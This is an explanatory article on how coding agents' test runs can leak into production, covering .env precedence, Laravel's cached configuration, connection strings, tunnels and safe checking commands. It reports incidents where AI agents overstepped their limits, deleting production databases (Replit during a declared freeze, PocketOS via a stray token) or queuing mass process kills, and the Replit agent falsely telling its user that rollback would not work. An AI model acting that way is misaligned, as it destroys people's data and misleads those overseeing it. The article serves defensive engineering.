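# When a coding agent's local test runs reach real systems

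## What a test run does and why it is treated as safe

Coding agents are language models that write software by reading and editing files, running commands and using the output to choose the next step. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. Much of what they run is the project's own automated tests, small programs that call part of the software and check the result. An agent edits the code, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again, a cycle called the run-test-fix loop.

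Developers generally regard the loop as safe because they expect it to stay on one machine, and it usually does. But a test run can connect to production, the systems and data that real users depend on, and delete records there or send mail to real customers. A run is a leak if whoever started it believed it was local but it read, changed or triggered something in a real system.

The loop is central to how agents work. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent asked to "fix the failing tests" will likely run the test suite (the project's whole set of tests), read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the suite again. OpenAI's *Best practices* advises users to have Codex run the relevant checks and confirm the result before they accept a change. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,745 public records of agents fixing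 bugs and found that agents ran code in every combination of agent and model.

### One test command, step by step

Suppose an agent working on an online shop runs `pytest`, a common test runner for Python. Several of the details below come from *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026), which closely documents how the open-source agent OpenDev works.

1. **The process starts.** The harness, meaning the software around the model, hands the command to the operating system. OpenDev's harness first compares it with a blocklist of catastrophic commands, such as one that erases the whole disk. `pytest` passes.
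2. **It inherits variables.** An environment variable is a named value that a program receives from the process that started it, often an address or a password. If a developer loaded a production password into the terminal and then launched the agent there, the test run normally has that password too.
3. **It loads settings.** These come from configuration files and often from a .env file, a text file of environment variables that many tools load automatically from the project folder. Tools differ in which value wins when two disagree.
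4. **It connects.** The settings supply a connection string, one line of text giving the host, port, database name, user and password for a database. On a well-configured machine the host is `localhost`, the computer's name for itself, and the database holds invented customers.
5. **It resets the data.** Fixtures, the data and code that put a system into a known state before a test and clean up after it, remove whatever the last run left behind. For a database this can mean deleting every table and building it again.
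6. **The tests run.** Some call a single function. Integration tests exercise several components together, sometimes including outside services such as a payment provider. Where the developers wanted no real call, they supply a mock, a stand-in that imitates the service.
7. **It cleans up.** The fixtures delete what the tests created. A run that crashes may never get this far, and neither may one that the harness stops: OpenDev's kills a command after 60 seconds without output, or after 600 seconds in all.
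8. **It returns text and an exit code.** The exit code is a number, zero for success and anything else for failure. OpenDev cuts text longer than 30,000 characters down to its first and last 10,000.

The test command is the same single word whatever the connection string contains. If step 4 uses a production host and a password that the production server accepts, the remaining steps can proceed exactly as before, and the agent may even see the same passing results.

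### Why agents run tests without asking

Agents work under a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's request. Bui published OpenDev's in full, and its section on safety reads: "You can freely take local, reversible actions like editing files or running tests." Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* offers developers a sample prompt in nearly the same words, except that the model is "encouraged" to take such actions. The OpenDev prompt also instructs the agent to run the project's tests after making changes. Users can exempt particular commands from the permission prompt, in which the agent asks a person to approve a command before running it. Anthropic gives `npm test`, the usual test command in JavaScript projects, as an example of a trusted command to exempt.

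Treating a test run as safe is sensible for most projects. Developers write tests to run over and over, and a suite that did lasting harm each time would soon be useless. They usually give the suite its own database and replace mail and payment services with mocks. If an agent had to ask before each run, it would interrupt its user so often that the loop of editing and testing would lose much of its value.

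Treating a test run as safe assumes that everything the run can reach is disposable. Benchmarks are designed to make this true, but nothing guarantees it on a developer's laptop. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) analyzed 143,209 agent runs on a benchmark that supplies an isolated test environment with every task. Much of what researchers know about agents' testing habits comes from settings like this one, where there is no production database to reach.

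Both published prompts require the agent to ask before dropping database tables or sending messages, but many test setups routinely drop tables, and an integration test may send a message. The prompts classify actions by the command the agent types, so a deletion inside a fixture counts as "running tests". The wording can also be read as excluding a suite that wipes a remote database, since it permits *local, reversible* actions and this is neither. But an agent could apply that reading only if it first found out where the suite connects, and the prompts give test runs as a standard example of an action that needs no such check.

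Claude Code's file edits are reversible because it saves a copy of each file before editing it. Anthropic states that these checkpoints cover only file changes, not actions that affect databases, outside services or deployments.

### GitHub's outage of 2010

The clearest case of a test run damaging a real system predates coding agents by more than a decade. GitHub, the site where many developers store and share code, used a continuous integration server, which runs the test suite automatically as developers change the code. GitHub's *Today's Outage* recounts that in 2010, while an engineer was upgrading the server, a configuration error caused it to run against the production environment instead of the testing environment.

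GitHub's test suite destroyed and re-created the database before every run. GitHub did this to give the tests a known, clean starting point and to let the same server test different branches of the code, which could need differently structured databases. On this occasion, the same step destroyed the production database.

GitHub staff immediately began restoring the most recent backup. The events table was large enough to slow the whole process, so they decided to leave it out and restore it gradually over the following days. Until then, users' dashboards and profiles could appear blank. Any changes made between the backup and the deletion were at risk. GitHub was restoring newly created users and repositories, but warned that changes to the state of pull requests (proposals to merge code) might be permanently lost. The site was down for several hours, according to a developer's blog post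 from the next day, *When buzzwords can't save you*.

The test suite destroyed the database it found, as it was designed to do. Nobody had typed a command to delete anything, and the suite had no bug that mattered here.

### Four conditions for damage

A leak does damage only when four conditions hold together. The run must have an address that leads to a real system. It must also have permission to act there, either through a live credential (a password, key or token that a real system accepts) or because the service doesn't require one. The machine must have a network route to that system. Finally, the run must perform an operation with consequences.

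| Condition | GitHub in 2010 | If it had been missing |
|---|---|---|
| Address of a real system | A configuration error pointed the tests at production | The suite would have reset the test database, as usual |
| Permission to act | The production database accepted the order to destroy it | The database would have refused, and the run would have stopped with an error |
| Network route | The testing machine could reach the production hosts | The connection would have failed |
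| Operation with consequences | The suite destroyed and re-created the database before every run | A suite that only read data would have left the database intact |

The entry on permission is inferred from the outcome, since the database would have survived if it had rejected the command. The evidence for the route is stronger, because the first item in GitHub's plan was to make production hosts unreachable from the testing machine. Someone will eventually make another configuration error, and blocking the route protects production even when the settings are wrong. GitHub's other two measures were to shrink the events table and to keep binary logs, a running record of changes that can be used to restore those made since the last backup. These measures make recovery faster and more complete but don't remove any of the four conditions.

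A sandbox can serve the same purpose for an agent as GitHub's blocked route. It is a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and credentials a program can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the sandbox setting for Codex determines, among other things, whether the agent's commands can use the network.

The consequences of a test run can include leaked data as well as deleted data. A test that prints a failed comparison may print a customer's record with it, and that output then goes to a language model that often runs on another company's servers. Even a test that only counts rows in a production table leaks information, though probably harmlessly.

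Leaks also differ from accidents in which an agent was openly working on live infrastructure. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real sessions and found that in the more severe cases agents ran destructive commands without authorization, including changes to cloud infrastructure that put user data at risk. Anthropic reports a near miss in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of containers on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs in progress. An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran. In cases like these a reviewer has some chance of catching the danger because it is visible in the command, whereas the command `pytest` doesn't show that a test run will reach a real system.

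Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that the share devoted to deploying, configuring and monitoring software rose from 14% to 21% between October 2025 and April 2026. Accidents during this work on running systems may become more common too, but they call for different precautions, and counting them as leaks would misrepresent how dangerous test runs are.

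### What agents change

None of the four conditions depends on an agent, but using one changes how often tests run, how closely anyone watches them, and how much whoever runs them knows about the machine.

Lin and colleagues counted an average of 8.8 test runs per task. The average ranged from 2.0 for GPT-5.2 in a minimal harness to 18.7 for Claude 4 Sonnet in an agent called OpenHands. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that four combinations of agent and model re-ran identical tests, without changing the code in between, in 50% to 83% of tasks. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) analyzes the work of a single developer's agents, which made 462,448 tool calls (individual actions such as a command or a file edit) on a laptop and two servers from February to October 2026.

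Risk does not rise in proportion to the number of runs, since even a thousand runs do no harm if the settings are right. But if the settings point at production and the suite resets its database, the first run erases the production data. Frequent runs matter because they leave people less time to notice a wrong setting before a run uses it. Effects such as emails and card charges also accumulate with each run.

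Agents may not need some of these test runs. Lin and colleagues tested agents on 200 benchmark bugs, comparing agents that had unlimited test runs with the same agents when they had no working test environment and were told not to run tests. For the two commercial agents, the difference in bugs fixed was 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The result may not carry over to larger work, because the bugs were public and well studied, and in over half of the cases the two commercial agents made only one edit to the code, whether or not it fixed the bug. Still, it suggests that someone who cannot yet isolate a test suite could let an agent write code without running it, with little effect on how many small bugs it fixes.

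People watch these runs less closely than they would watch their own. In Anthropic's data, each user instruction set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Users made only about 20% of the decisions about execution, such as which commands to run. Anthropic found in 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with those prompts switched off. Most of the approved commands are surely harmless, but a hurried user is especially unlikely to question a test command.

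The agent also did not set up the machine. Hu and colleagues traced part of the repeated testing to agents that did not know a project's proper test runner or configuration. In one task, Claude Code ran a test of Django, a Python web framework, eight times in the same way and got the same module error each time. OpenAI likewise attributes many apparent quality problems in Codex's work to setup problems, such as a wrong working directory. In a benchmark, such confusion wastes time and money. On a computer used for real work, the person who configured it might remember that last week's debugging left a production address in the .env file. An agent starting a new session won't know this unless someone wrote it down, and when a test fails to connect, it may try to fix the connection settings.

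## Which settings and credentials a test run picks up

Tests often find their database through an environment variable such as `DATABASE_URL`, which holds a connection string. Several files and programs can set that variable, and if their values differ, the run uses only one. A person has to know which one to judge whether the run is local.

### Where a value can come from

The shell, which runs commands in a terminal, passes its variables to the agent, and the agent normally passes them to the tests. Anthropic describes three ways to give Claude Code a variable: set it in the terminal before starting the agent, add it to a startup file such as `~/.zshrc`, or put it in Claude Code's own settings file. A value set in the terminal is lost when that terminal closes, but values set in either file apply to every later session.

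The zsh shell reads a startup file called `.zshenv` each time it starts, even to run a single command. *Every Bash Command Triggered Touch ID* (2026) is a developer's account of using that file to fetch two access tokens from a password manager. Claude Code opened a new shell for each command, so each command brought up a fingerprint prompt, dozens in a typical session. The developer then moved the tokens into static .env files, which ended the prompts but left the tokens on disk. If someone writes a token directly into `.zshenv`, every test run that starts from zsh receives it without a prompt.

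Settings can also come from the project folder. Besides the ordinary `.env` file, there may be a version for tests, which the JavaScript web framework Next.js calls `.env.test` and the PHP web framework Laravel calls `.env.testing`. The test runner may have its own settings file, such as `phpunit.xml` for PHP's PHPUnit. A framework may also keep a saved copy of settings it worked out earlier. The code itself can contain a default for when a variable isn't set. That default is usually harmless, but if it is a shared server's address, clearing every variable will send the tests to that server.

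Live credentials end up in these files for ordinary reasons. For example, some outside services have no test mode, so a developer needs a real key to try them.

### Which value wins

There is no common rule for which settings and credentials a test run picks up. Node.js's *Environment Variables* points out that .env files have no formal specification, and the programs that load them differ in which files they read and in what order.

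The JavaScript package dotenv, which popularized these files, doesn't change variables that already exist. If a developer gives it several files, it uses the first value it finds for each variable. The `override` option reverses both rules, so that file values replace existing variables and later files replace values from earlier ones.

Next.js looks in five places and stops at the first value it finds:

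1. the variables the process already has
2. `.env.test.local`, when the variable `NODE_ENV` is `test` (`.env.development.local` when it is `development`, and so on)
3. `.env.local`, which it skips when `NODE_ENV` is `test`
4. `.env.test`, or again the file that matches `NODE_ENV`
5. `.env`

Suppose an online shop has four competing values for `DATABASE_URL`. Someone exported the production address in a terminal and later launched the agent from the same terminal. The file `.env.local` points to a staging database, a shared copy for trying out changes before release. Two other files point to databases on the developer's machine: `.env.test` to a disposable one, and `.env` to the developer's own working database.

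| Loader | Database the tests use | After removing the terminal's value |
|---|---|---|
| Next.js, `NODE_ENV` is `test` | Production | Disposable test database |
| Next.js, `NODE_ENV` is `development` | Production | Staging |
| dotenv with its default options | Production | Developer's working database |
| dotenv, told to read `.env.local` and then `.env` | Production | Staging |
| dotenv reading `.env`, with `override` on | Developer's working database | Developer's working database |

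In the top row, the Next.js loader finds the production address in the first place it checks and stops there. It doesn't use the safe local address in `.env.test`, the file the developer wrote for this situation, so someone who checks only that file won't see the problem. On macOS and Linux, `env -u DATABASE_URL npm test` removes the variable for one run. This makes the run safe in the top row, but with dotenv's default options the tests then use the developer's working database, which a fixture may well erase.

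Turning on `override` fixes the problem in this example only because the address in `.env` is harmless. If `.env` held the production address, `override` would replace a safe value that someone had deliberately set in the terminal.

Giving priority to existing variables makes sense on a server, where operators set the real values outside the code. Heroku's *Rails Database Connection Behavior* (last updated in 2019) explains this choice for Rails, a web framework for Ruby. Developers had committed settings that pointed to `localhost`, which failed on Heroku because its databases run on other machines. Since version 4.1, Rails has therefore used `DATABASE_URL` in every environment where it is set, and its host, port, database name, user and password override those in the project's `database.yml` file. On a laptop, the same rule means that a production address set in the terminal overrides a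 correct test section in `database.yml`, unless that section has a `url` entry, which takes precedence over `DATABASE_URL`.

PHPUnit behaves similarly. One of its own test files, *PhpHandlerTest.php* (in Debian's copy), checks that values from `phpunit.xml` do not overwrite existing variables unless the developer has marked them to be forced. A Laravel project can therefore have the right database in `phpunit.xml` and still use a different one set by the terminal or a container.

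### When the agent loads the .env file itself

These orders of precedence assume that nothing has loaded .env before the tests start, but an agent can load it earlier. Knostic's *Claude loads secrets without permission* describes how Dor Munis got a proxy authentication error when he tried to log in to Claude Code, although a direct request to Anthropic's servers worked. Debug output showed that Claude Code was using a proxy address from a .env file in one of his project folders.

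If an agent loads `.env` into its own process and passes those variables on, they are already set when the tests start. Next.js normally gives `.env` the lowest priority, but these values now override everything else, including `.env.test`. Tests that are safe when a developer runs them by hand could therefore reach production when the agent runs the same command. Knostic's account concerns a proxy setting, not a database, and Claude Code changes often, so it's better to test the installed version than to assume it does or doesn't pass these variables on.

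The one report of this kind of damage from a test run is a user's complaint, numbered 401, listed in cc-safe-setup, a collection of safety scripts for Claude Code. The user complained that Claude loaded a .env file containing a production database address and ran tests that wiped the database. The listing gives the cause as the loading of .env into the shell. The account is second-hand, one sentence long, and omits the test command and the settings involved, so it can't establish whether the agent or the test framework loaded the file. It is plausible, since either route would produce the same result, but it is weak evidence.

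Prisma, a company that makes database tools, describes a related case in *Stop your AI agent dropping your database*. A request to change a database's structure ended with 87 dropped tables because the .env file pointed at production and nothing in the tool checked where the address led. The agent was working on the database openly, so this wasn't a leak in the sense used here, but a test run in that folder could have picked up the same address.

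Even if the agent's file-reading tool is completely blocked from opening .env, the test process can still open the file, as it does when a developer runs the tests. eve.gd's *Claude Code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) judges Claude's guardrails for such files insufficient and calls for stronger ways to deny access.

Correcting the .env file may not take effect immediately either, because a running process keeps the variables it started with. A terminal opened before the edit can go on supplying the old address. In the forum thread *Cursor 1.0 broke ENV forwarding from Cursor -> MCP server*, a user of the code editor Cursor complained that its terminal had reused a previous .env file. The user lost data and had to recover it from a backup.

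### How Laravel's cached configuration erases the ordinary database

Laravel tests can run without using any of their test settings, even when every setting is correct. A typical project's `phpunit.xml` selects SQLite, a small database engine, and a database named `:memory:`, which exists only in memory and disappears when the tests finish. Normally, PHPUnit sets these values as environment variables, then Laravel runs its configuration files, which read the variables, and connects to the temporary database.

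Two commands are enough to break this:

```
php artisan config:cache
php artisan test
```

Laravel's `config:cache` command runs the configuration files once and saves the results in `bootstrap/cache/config.php`. Developers use it to make a deployed site start faster. Laravel's *Configuration* explains that once this saved copy exists, the framework no longer loads `.env`. PHPUnit still sets its variables on the next test run, but the configuration files that would have read them don't run. Laravel instead takes the database address from the saved copy, which holds the address of the ordinary database.

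The damage comes from RefreshDatabase, a helper that many Laravel tests use to get a clean database. It drops every existing table, rebuilds them from the project's migrations (scripts that define the database's structure), and then runs each test inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database can undo. Undoing a transaction reverses a test's changes to the new, empty tables, but it can't restore the records in the dropped ones.

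In *How I destroyed the staging database*, Deleu (2017) describes working on a local copy of a project that used the developers' shared staging database, which held enough data to test a feature's performance. Deleu also cached the configuration for the performance test. Satisfied with the speed, Deleu started the next feature by writing a new test. The test failed as expected, because the feature didn't exist yet, but then someone in the room asked what had happened to the staging database. Deleu restored a snapshot from five minutes earlier, and staging was working again within about 20 minutes. No customer data was involved.

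The test runner prints an ordinary report. Tests that supply their own records can pass, because the rebuilt tables have the right structure. The run may take longer than usual because it is rebuilding a real database instead of one in memory, but an agent that reads only the test results would probably go on to its next edit.

Laravel's RefreshDatabase helper drops and rebuilds the tables at the start of each test run, because its record of having rebuilt them lasts only until the test process ends. Laravel's *Database Testing* states that the helper does not migrate a database whose structure is up to date and only wraps the test in a transaction, but this is true only of later tests in a run. Laravel News, a site for Laravel developers, warns that running database tests with cached credentials will drop the tables.

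The remedy is one line, to be run before the tests:

```
php artisan config:clear
```

Running `config:clear` deletes the saved copy of the configuration, so Laravel reads the test settings again. Laravel's *Testing* tells developers to do this, and the configuration guide advises against caching the configuration during local development. People still forget to clear it. In *Running `php artisan test` deletes my database*, a forum thread started by bryanhoffman, another user wrote two years later that the problem remained and that forgetting `config:clear` once meant losing the database.

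Participants in that thread also noticed that a new Laravel project includes a safer command, `composer run test`, which clears the saved configuration before running the tests. An agent that runs `php artisan test` or PHPUnit directly skips the clearing step, so a project's instructions to its agents should name the composer command. One participant posted a check for the test setup file that stops the run if `bootstrap/cache/config.php` exists. This check is the better protection because it works whichever command the agent chooses. An agent that had tried out a deployment script could leave the saved file behind. The file is easy to overlook because a standard Laravel project excludes it from version control, so it doesn't appear among the agent's changes.

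Clearing the cache won't help if a project has no test database configured. That may have been bryanhoffman's problem. One reply suggested that a new Laravel 11 project uses the ordinary database for tests until the developer edits `phpunit.xml`.

### Credentials that no project setting mentions

A test can also get permission to act on a real system from the developer's user account on the machine, often through a cloud provider's software library. If no variable supplies a key, Amazon's libraries look in the user's home folder for a saved profile, normally the one named `default`. On a cloud server, they can also request temporary credentials from the provider. A test that uploads a file without a mock may therefore succeed on a developer's laptop, using that developer's full permissions, even if the project contains no key.

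Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, stores the user's clusters and the selected context (a cluster, a user and a default section of the cluster) in a configuration file. The selection persists across terminals. If a developer leaves the production context selected after reading logs, a later integration test that creates and deletes resources will do so in production unless it specifies its own context.

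An SSH agent (unrelated to AI agents) is a background program that holds unlocked keys for logging in to other computers. Other programs find it through the environment variable `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`, which contains a file path, not a secret. A test that copies a file to a server or opens a tunnel to a database can log in through the SSH agent without a password prompt. The standard client library for the PostgreSQL database looks up missing passwords in a file called `.pgpass` in the home folder, so a connection string without a password may still open a production database.

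A test run can also pick up credentials from an old working copy. Developers usually keep .env out of version control so that the secrets aren't published, but this means switching branches doesn't update the file. Deleting a key from a project's main copy leaves it in every other folder where someone once worked on the project. By default, dotenv reads .env from the folder in which the process starts, so the same test command can load different credentials in `shop` and `shop-old`. OpenAI lists starting in the wrong folder among the common setup problems, and an agent that did this would load the wrong file without any error.

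Agents have already caused damage with credentials they came across in this way. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) reports one case, as told by Jer Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS. Crane said that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a live database volume and its backups. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes another incident, in which an agent inherited production credentials from a stray .env file. Crane's agent went further than a test suite would by picking up the token and using it, but any test code that loads a file containing a token has the same access to it.

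### The setup guide with production credentials

A person can also put a production credential into the test settings while following setup instructions. *First-day-on-the-job dev* (2017), in The Register, reports on a Reddit post by an anonymous employee who described doing this on the first day of their first job. The company's setup guide told new developers to run a script that created a personal database and printed its address, user name and password, then to copy those values into their settings. The employee instead copied the values printed in the guide, which belonged to the production database.

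The employee then ran the tests, which cleared existing data between runs and so emptied the production database. About half an hour passed before anyone worked out what had happened. The chief technology officer told the employee to leave and never come back.

The story rests on the anonymous post. Quartz's *The tech world is rallying around a young developer* includes the caveat "if the story is real", and neither outlet names the company. The sequence is technically ordinary, though. The guide supplied the address and the permission, the employee's machine evidently had a route to the server, and the tests performed the deletion. According to Quartz, Reddit users thought the employee had made one mistake and the company several, including poor security and the lack of a backup.

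An agent setting up a project works from the same kind of document. If the README contains a complete connection string, an agent trying to get a failing test suite to connect may well copy it into .env. The agent has even less reason than a new employee to suspect that an example is real. Guides should contain only placeholder credentials that no server accepts.

### Listing what a run will inherit

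Checking is safest before the first test run, and it should be done in the agent's own session because a separate terminal may have different variables. Plain `env` and `cat .env` would print passwords into text that is then sent to the model. The commands below print names and addresses instead, and work on macOS and Linux.

1. **List the variable names.** This command prints names only:

   ```
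   awk 'BEGIN { for (name in ENVIRON) print name }' | sort
   ```

The common command for listing environment variable names, `env | cut -d= -f1`, can print parts of a private key, because some keys span several lines. Variables such as `DATABASE_URL`, `APP_ENV` and `AWS_PROFILE` are worth checking because they can override the project's test settings.

2. **Find out whether the agent loads .env.** Add the line `DOTENV_CANARY=1` to .env, restart the agent and have it run `printenv DOTENV_CANARY`. If the command prints 1, something loaded the file before any test began, and its values will usually beat those in `.env.test`.

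3. **List the settings files and the names in them.** The first command shows the current folder, the second finds the files below it, and the third prints the capitalized variable names in the current folder's files:

   ```
   pwd
   find . -name '.env*' -not -path '*/node_modules/*'
   grep -HoE '^(export +)?[A-Z_][A-Z0-9_]* *=' .env*
   ```

4. **Print the winning address without its password.** This has to use the project's own loader, in a script that connects to nothing. For Next.js, save the following as `check-db.cjs` and run it with `node check-db.cjs`:

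   ```js
   process.env.NODE_ENV ??= "test";
   require("@next/env").loadEnvConfig(process.cwd());
   try {
     const db = new URL(process.env.DATABASE_URL);
     console.log(db.hostname, db.pathname);
   } catch {
     console.log("DATABASE_URL is missing or malformed");
   }
   ```

Without the `catch` line, Node.js may print the whole string, including the password, if it can't parse it. A project that uses dotenv should load it here with the same options as its tests. Dotenv's log line gives the file name and the number of variables, but doesn't show which database address is in effect. In Laravel, the first step is to run `ls bootstrap/cache/config.php` and clear the cache if the file exists. `php artisan config:show database` is best avoided because it displays the values.

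5. **Check the credentials in the user's account.** Commands for tools that aren't installed will simply fail:

   ```
   kubectl config current-context
   aws configure list-profiles
   ssh-add -l
   ls ~/.pgpass
   ```

These show the selected Kubernetes context, the names of Amazon profiles, the fingerprints of loaded SSH keys and whether a PostgreSQL password file exists. The tests can use a production entry in any of them, even if the address in step 4 is local. The surest response is to remove that entry from the agent's environment.

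## Where a connection string leads

An address that looks local can still lead to production, so knowing which connection string a test run loads isn't enough to tell whether the run is safe. `localhost:5432` may be one end of a tunnel to a company's live database, and a host named `db` may be a container on one network and a real server on another. The examples use PostgreSQL, but most other databases have the same problems.

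### The parts of a connection string

Suppose the online shop's tests use this one:

```
postgresql://shop:s3cret@localhost:5432/shop_test?sslmode=require
```

Here `shop` is the user, `s3cret` the password, `localhost` the host, `5432` the port (a numbered entry point on that machine) and `shop_test` the database. The option at the end requires encryption. According to PostgreSQL's *Database Connection Control Functions*, everything after `postgresql://` is optional. If a part is missing, PostgreSQL's standard client library, libpq, takes it from an environment variable, or uses a default if that variable isn't set.

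| Missing part | Variable that libpq tries first | Default |
|---|---|---|
| User | `PGUSER` | The name of the operating system account running the program |
| Password | `PGPASSWORD` | A matching entry in `.pgpass`, if there is one |
| Host | `PGHOST` | A socket on the same machine (a file that local programs connect through), or `localhost` on Windows |
| Port | `PGPORT` | Usually 5432 |
| Database | `PGDATABASE` | The same as the user name |

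The default port can differ because whoever builds the software chooses it. Fujitsu's *Using the C Library (libpq)* gives 27500.

The string `postgresql:///shop_test` has no host, so it normally opens a database on the laptop. But if someone set `PGHOST` in the terminal an hour ago to look at production, the same string now leads to the production server.

Even a string that contains `localhost` may not lead there. An option called `hostaddr` gives a numeric address, and libpq connects to that address whatever the host is:

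```
postgresql://shop@localhost/shop_test?hostaddr=10.0.4.7
```

A script that prints only the host would show `localhost` for this string, although the connection goes to 10.0.4.7. The environment variable `PGHOSTADDR` should have the same effect without appearing in the string.

A string can also list several hosts, such as `localhost:5432,db.internal:5432`. Libpq tries them in order until one accepts a connection, so tests with this string use the local database if it is running and `db.internal` if it isn't. If a server answers but rejects the login, for example because the password is wrong, libpq doesn't try the next one.

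Some programs, including many written for Node.js, read connection strings with their own code instead of libpq and may treat these details differently.

### What may be listening on localhost:5432

`localhost:5432` identifies an entry point on the laptop, and any program can listen there. It may be a PostgreSQL server that the developer installed. It may be Docker, a tool for running containers, passing connections to a database in one of them. Or it may be a tunnel, which a developer can open with a single command:

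```
ssh -N -L 5432:shop-db.internal:5432 bastion.example.com
```

Developers use tunnels when a production database accepts connections only from inside the company's network. The `ssh` program listens on port 5432 of the laptop and carries each connection to the bastion, a gateway machine that the company exposes to outside connections. The bastion then connects to `shop-db.internal`. The Kubernetes command `kubectl port-forward` and cloud providers' database proxies work similarly.

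Suppose a developer stops the local database to free its port, opens this tunnel to investigate a customer's complaint, and leaves it open. Every test run that uses `localhost:5432` now goes to the production server, although no file or variable has changed. Production should reject the password in the test settings, which may prevent damage. That protection fails if the team uses the same password everywhere, or if the test string has no password and the developer saved the production one in `.pgpass` under `localhost`, as people do to make a tunnel convenient.

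A tunnel and a local database can use the same port number. The name `localhost` usually resolves to two addresses, `127.0.0.1` and `::1`, and a different program can listen on each. Libpq tries both, so if one program stops, the next test run may connect to the other.

On macOS and Linux, this command lists the programs that are listening:

```
lsof -nP -iTCP:5432 -sTCP:LISTEN
```

The first column shows `postgres` for an installed server, a name beginning with `docker` or `com.docker` for a container, and `ssh` or `kubectl` for a tunnel. On Linux, the command may need `sudo` to show other users' programs. A container may hold a proxy to a remote database, so a Docker entry doesn't prove the connection is safe.

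When the agent runs in a container, `localhost` normally refers to the container rather than the laptop. But Docker Desktop also provides the name `host.docker.internal`, which refers to the laptop and can be used to reach any tunnel open there. Tests in a container often use that name to connect to a database outside it.

Encryption settings offer little protection here. `sslmode=require` encrypts the connection but doesn't check that the server's certificate matches the hostname. The stricter `verify-full` does, and would reject most tunnels because a production server's certificate rarely covers `localhost`. It would also reject a typical local database, which has no suitable certificate, so few developers could use it in their test settings.

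### Names that depend on the network

Libpq has to look up a host name to find its address, and the result can depend on where the lookup happens. A company may run an internal name server that resolves `db.shop.example` to its production database, while public name servers resolve it to a demonstration server or not at all. When a developer connects to the company's private network, the same connection string starts to lead to the production database.

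Short names are riskier. Docker Compose, a tool that starts a group of containers together, lets the containers reach each other by name, and many projects call their database `db`. If someone runs the same tests outside Compose, the laptop may add the company's domain and look for `db.corp.example.com`, which could be a real server. An agent that gives up on a broken container setup and runs the tests directly would create this risk. In Kubernetes, a short name such as `postgres` normally leads to the service in the same namespace (a named section of the cluster), so the same string can lead to a test database in one namespace and the live one in another.

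This command shows what `db` currently means. It has to run in the same place as the tests:

```
python3 -c 'import socket; print({a[4][0] for a in socket.getaddrinfo("db", 5432)})'
```

An answer such as 10.0.4.7 is a private address, which isn't reachable from the public internet. A private address isn't necessarily safe to run tests against, because well-protected production databases usually have one.

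Two different host names can also lead to the same database. On Replit, a platform where people build and host apps with an AI agent, a production database may have a direct address and a second one with `-pooler` added to the host name. A safety script that blocks only the direct address would still allow connections through the `-pooler` address.

### A test database on a production server

One PostgreSQL server can hold many databases, and some teams keep `shop_test` on the same server as the live `shop`. A reset that stays inside `shop_test` won't touch customers' records, but a heavy test suite takes memory, disk space and connections away from real users. Database user accounts are shared across the whole server, so a fixture that deletes or changes one also affects the live shop. If the test account can also open `shop`, changing the database name at the end of the connection string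 is enough to reach the live database.

The name in the string may not even be the name of the database that opens. Busy sites often put a connection pool in front of a database, a program that keeps a set of connections open and shares them among clients. PgBouncer is a common one for PostgreSQL, and its settings might include these lines:

```
[databases]
shop_test = host=10.0.4.7 dbname=shop
* = host=10.0.4.7
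```

The first line sends any client that requests `shop_test` to `shop`. Someone might write it to keep an old program working after renaming a database. The second line is a fallback for every name without its own entry. VMware explains that the pool passes on the name the client requested unless the settings give another.

### Shared resources at Replit and PocketOS

People label sessions, tasks and variables with words such as "development" and "staging", often without separating the underlying data. Two well-known accidents involved such labels. According to published accounts, an agent issued the destructive command itself in both cases, rather than through an ordinary test run.

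In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit's agent when it deleted a live database, even though he had declared a freeze on all changes. Fortune reported that the database held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that rolling the database back wouldn't work, but he recovered the data manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and announced that development and production databases would be separated automatically. The development session and the live app had evidently been using the same database. The agent said it had panicked when queries came back empty, but this explanation deserves little weight because the agent had been wrong about the rollback.

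Replit now gives each app a development database and a production database. Its agent can't modify the production database, but can read a replica, a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. The agent's changes to the structure of the development database still reach production when the user publishes the app, but Replit first flags any that could remove data and asks the user to approve them.

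Replit's environment variables are still easy to misread. The development workspace and the published app both use the name `DATABASE_URL`, with different values. `REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT` can be `production` even in the development workspace, because it describes Replit's platform rather than the user's app, so a test setup that refused to run whenever it found that value would block safe runs. `REPLIT_DEPLOYMENT=1` identifies the published app.

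Under Replit's older system, copying an app also copied its `DATABASE_URL`, so the original, the copy and the published versions of both shared one database. Tests run in the copy could have changed the original app's live data. Replit shut down these shared databases on June 8, 2026.

In April 2026, a Cursor agent working on a routine task in staging deleted PocketOS's production database. Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. A single request with a stray token deleted the database in nine seconds.

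It isn't clear whether staging and production shared the volume. Crane quotes the agent as saying it guessed the deletion would affect only staging and didn't check whether the environments shared a volume ID, but that doesn't establish that they did. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, simply calls it a production volume. Either way, the agent's token could delete things outside staging, even though its task was in staging.

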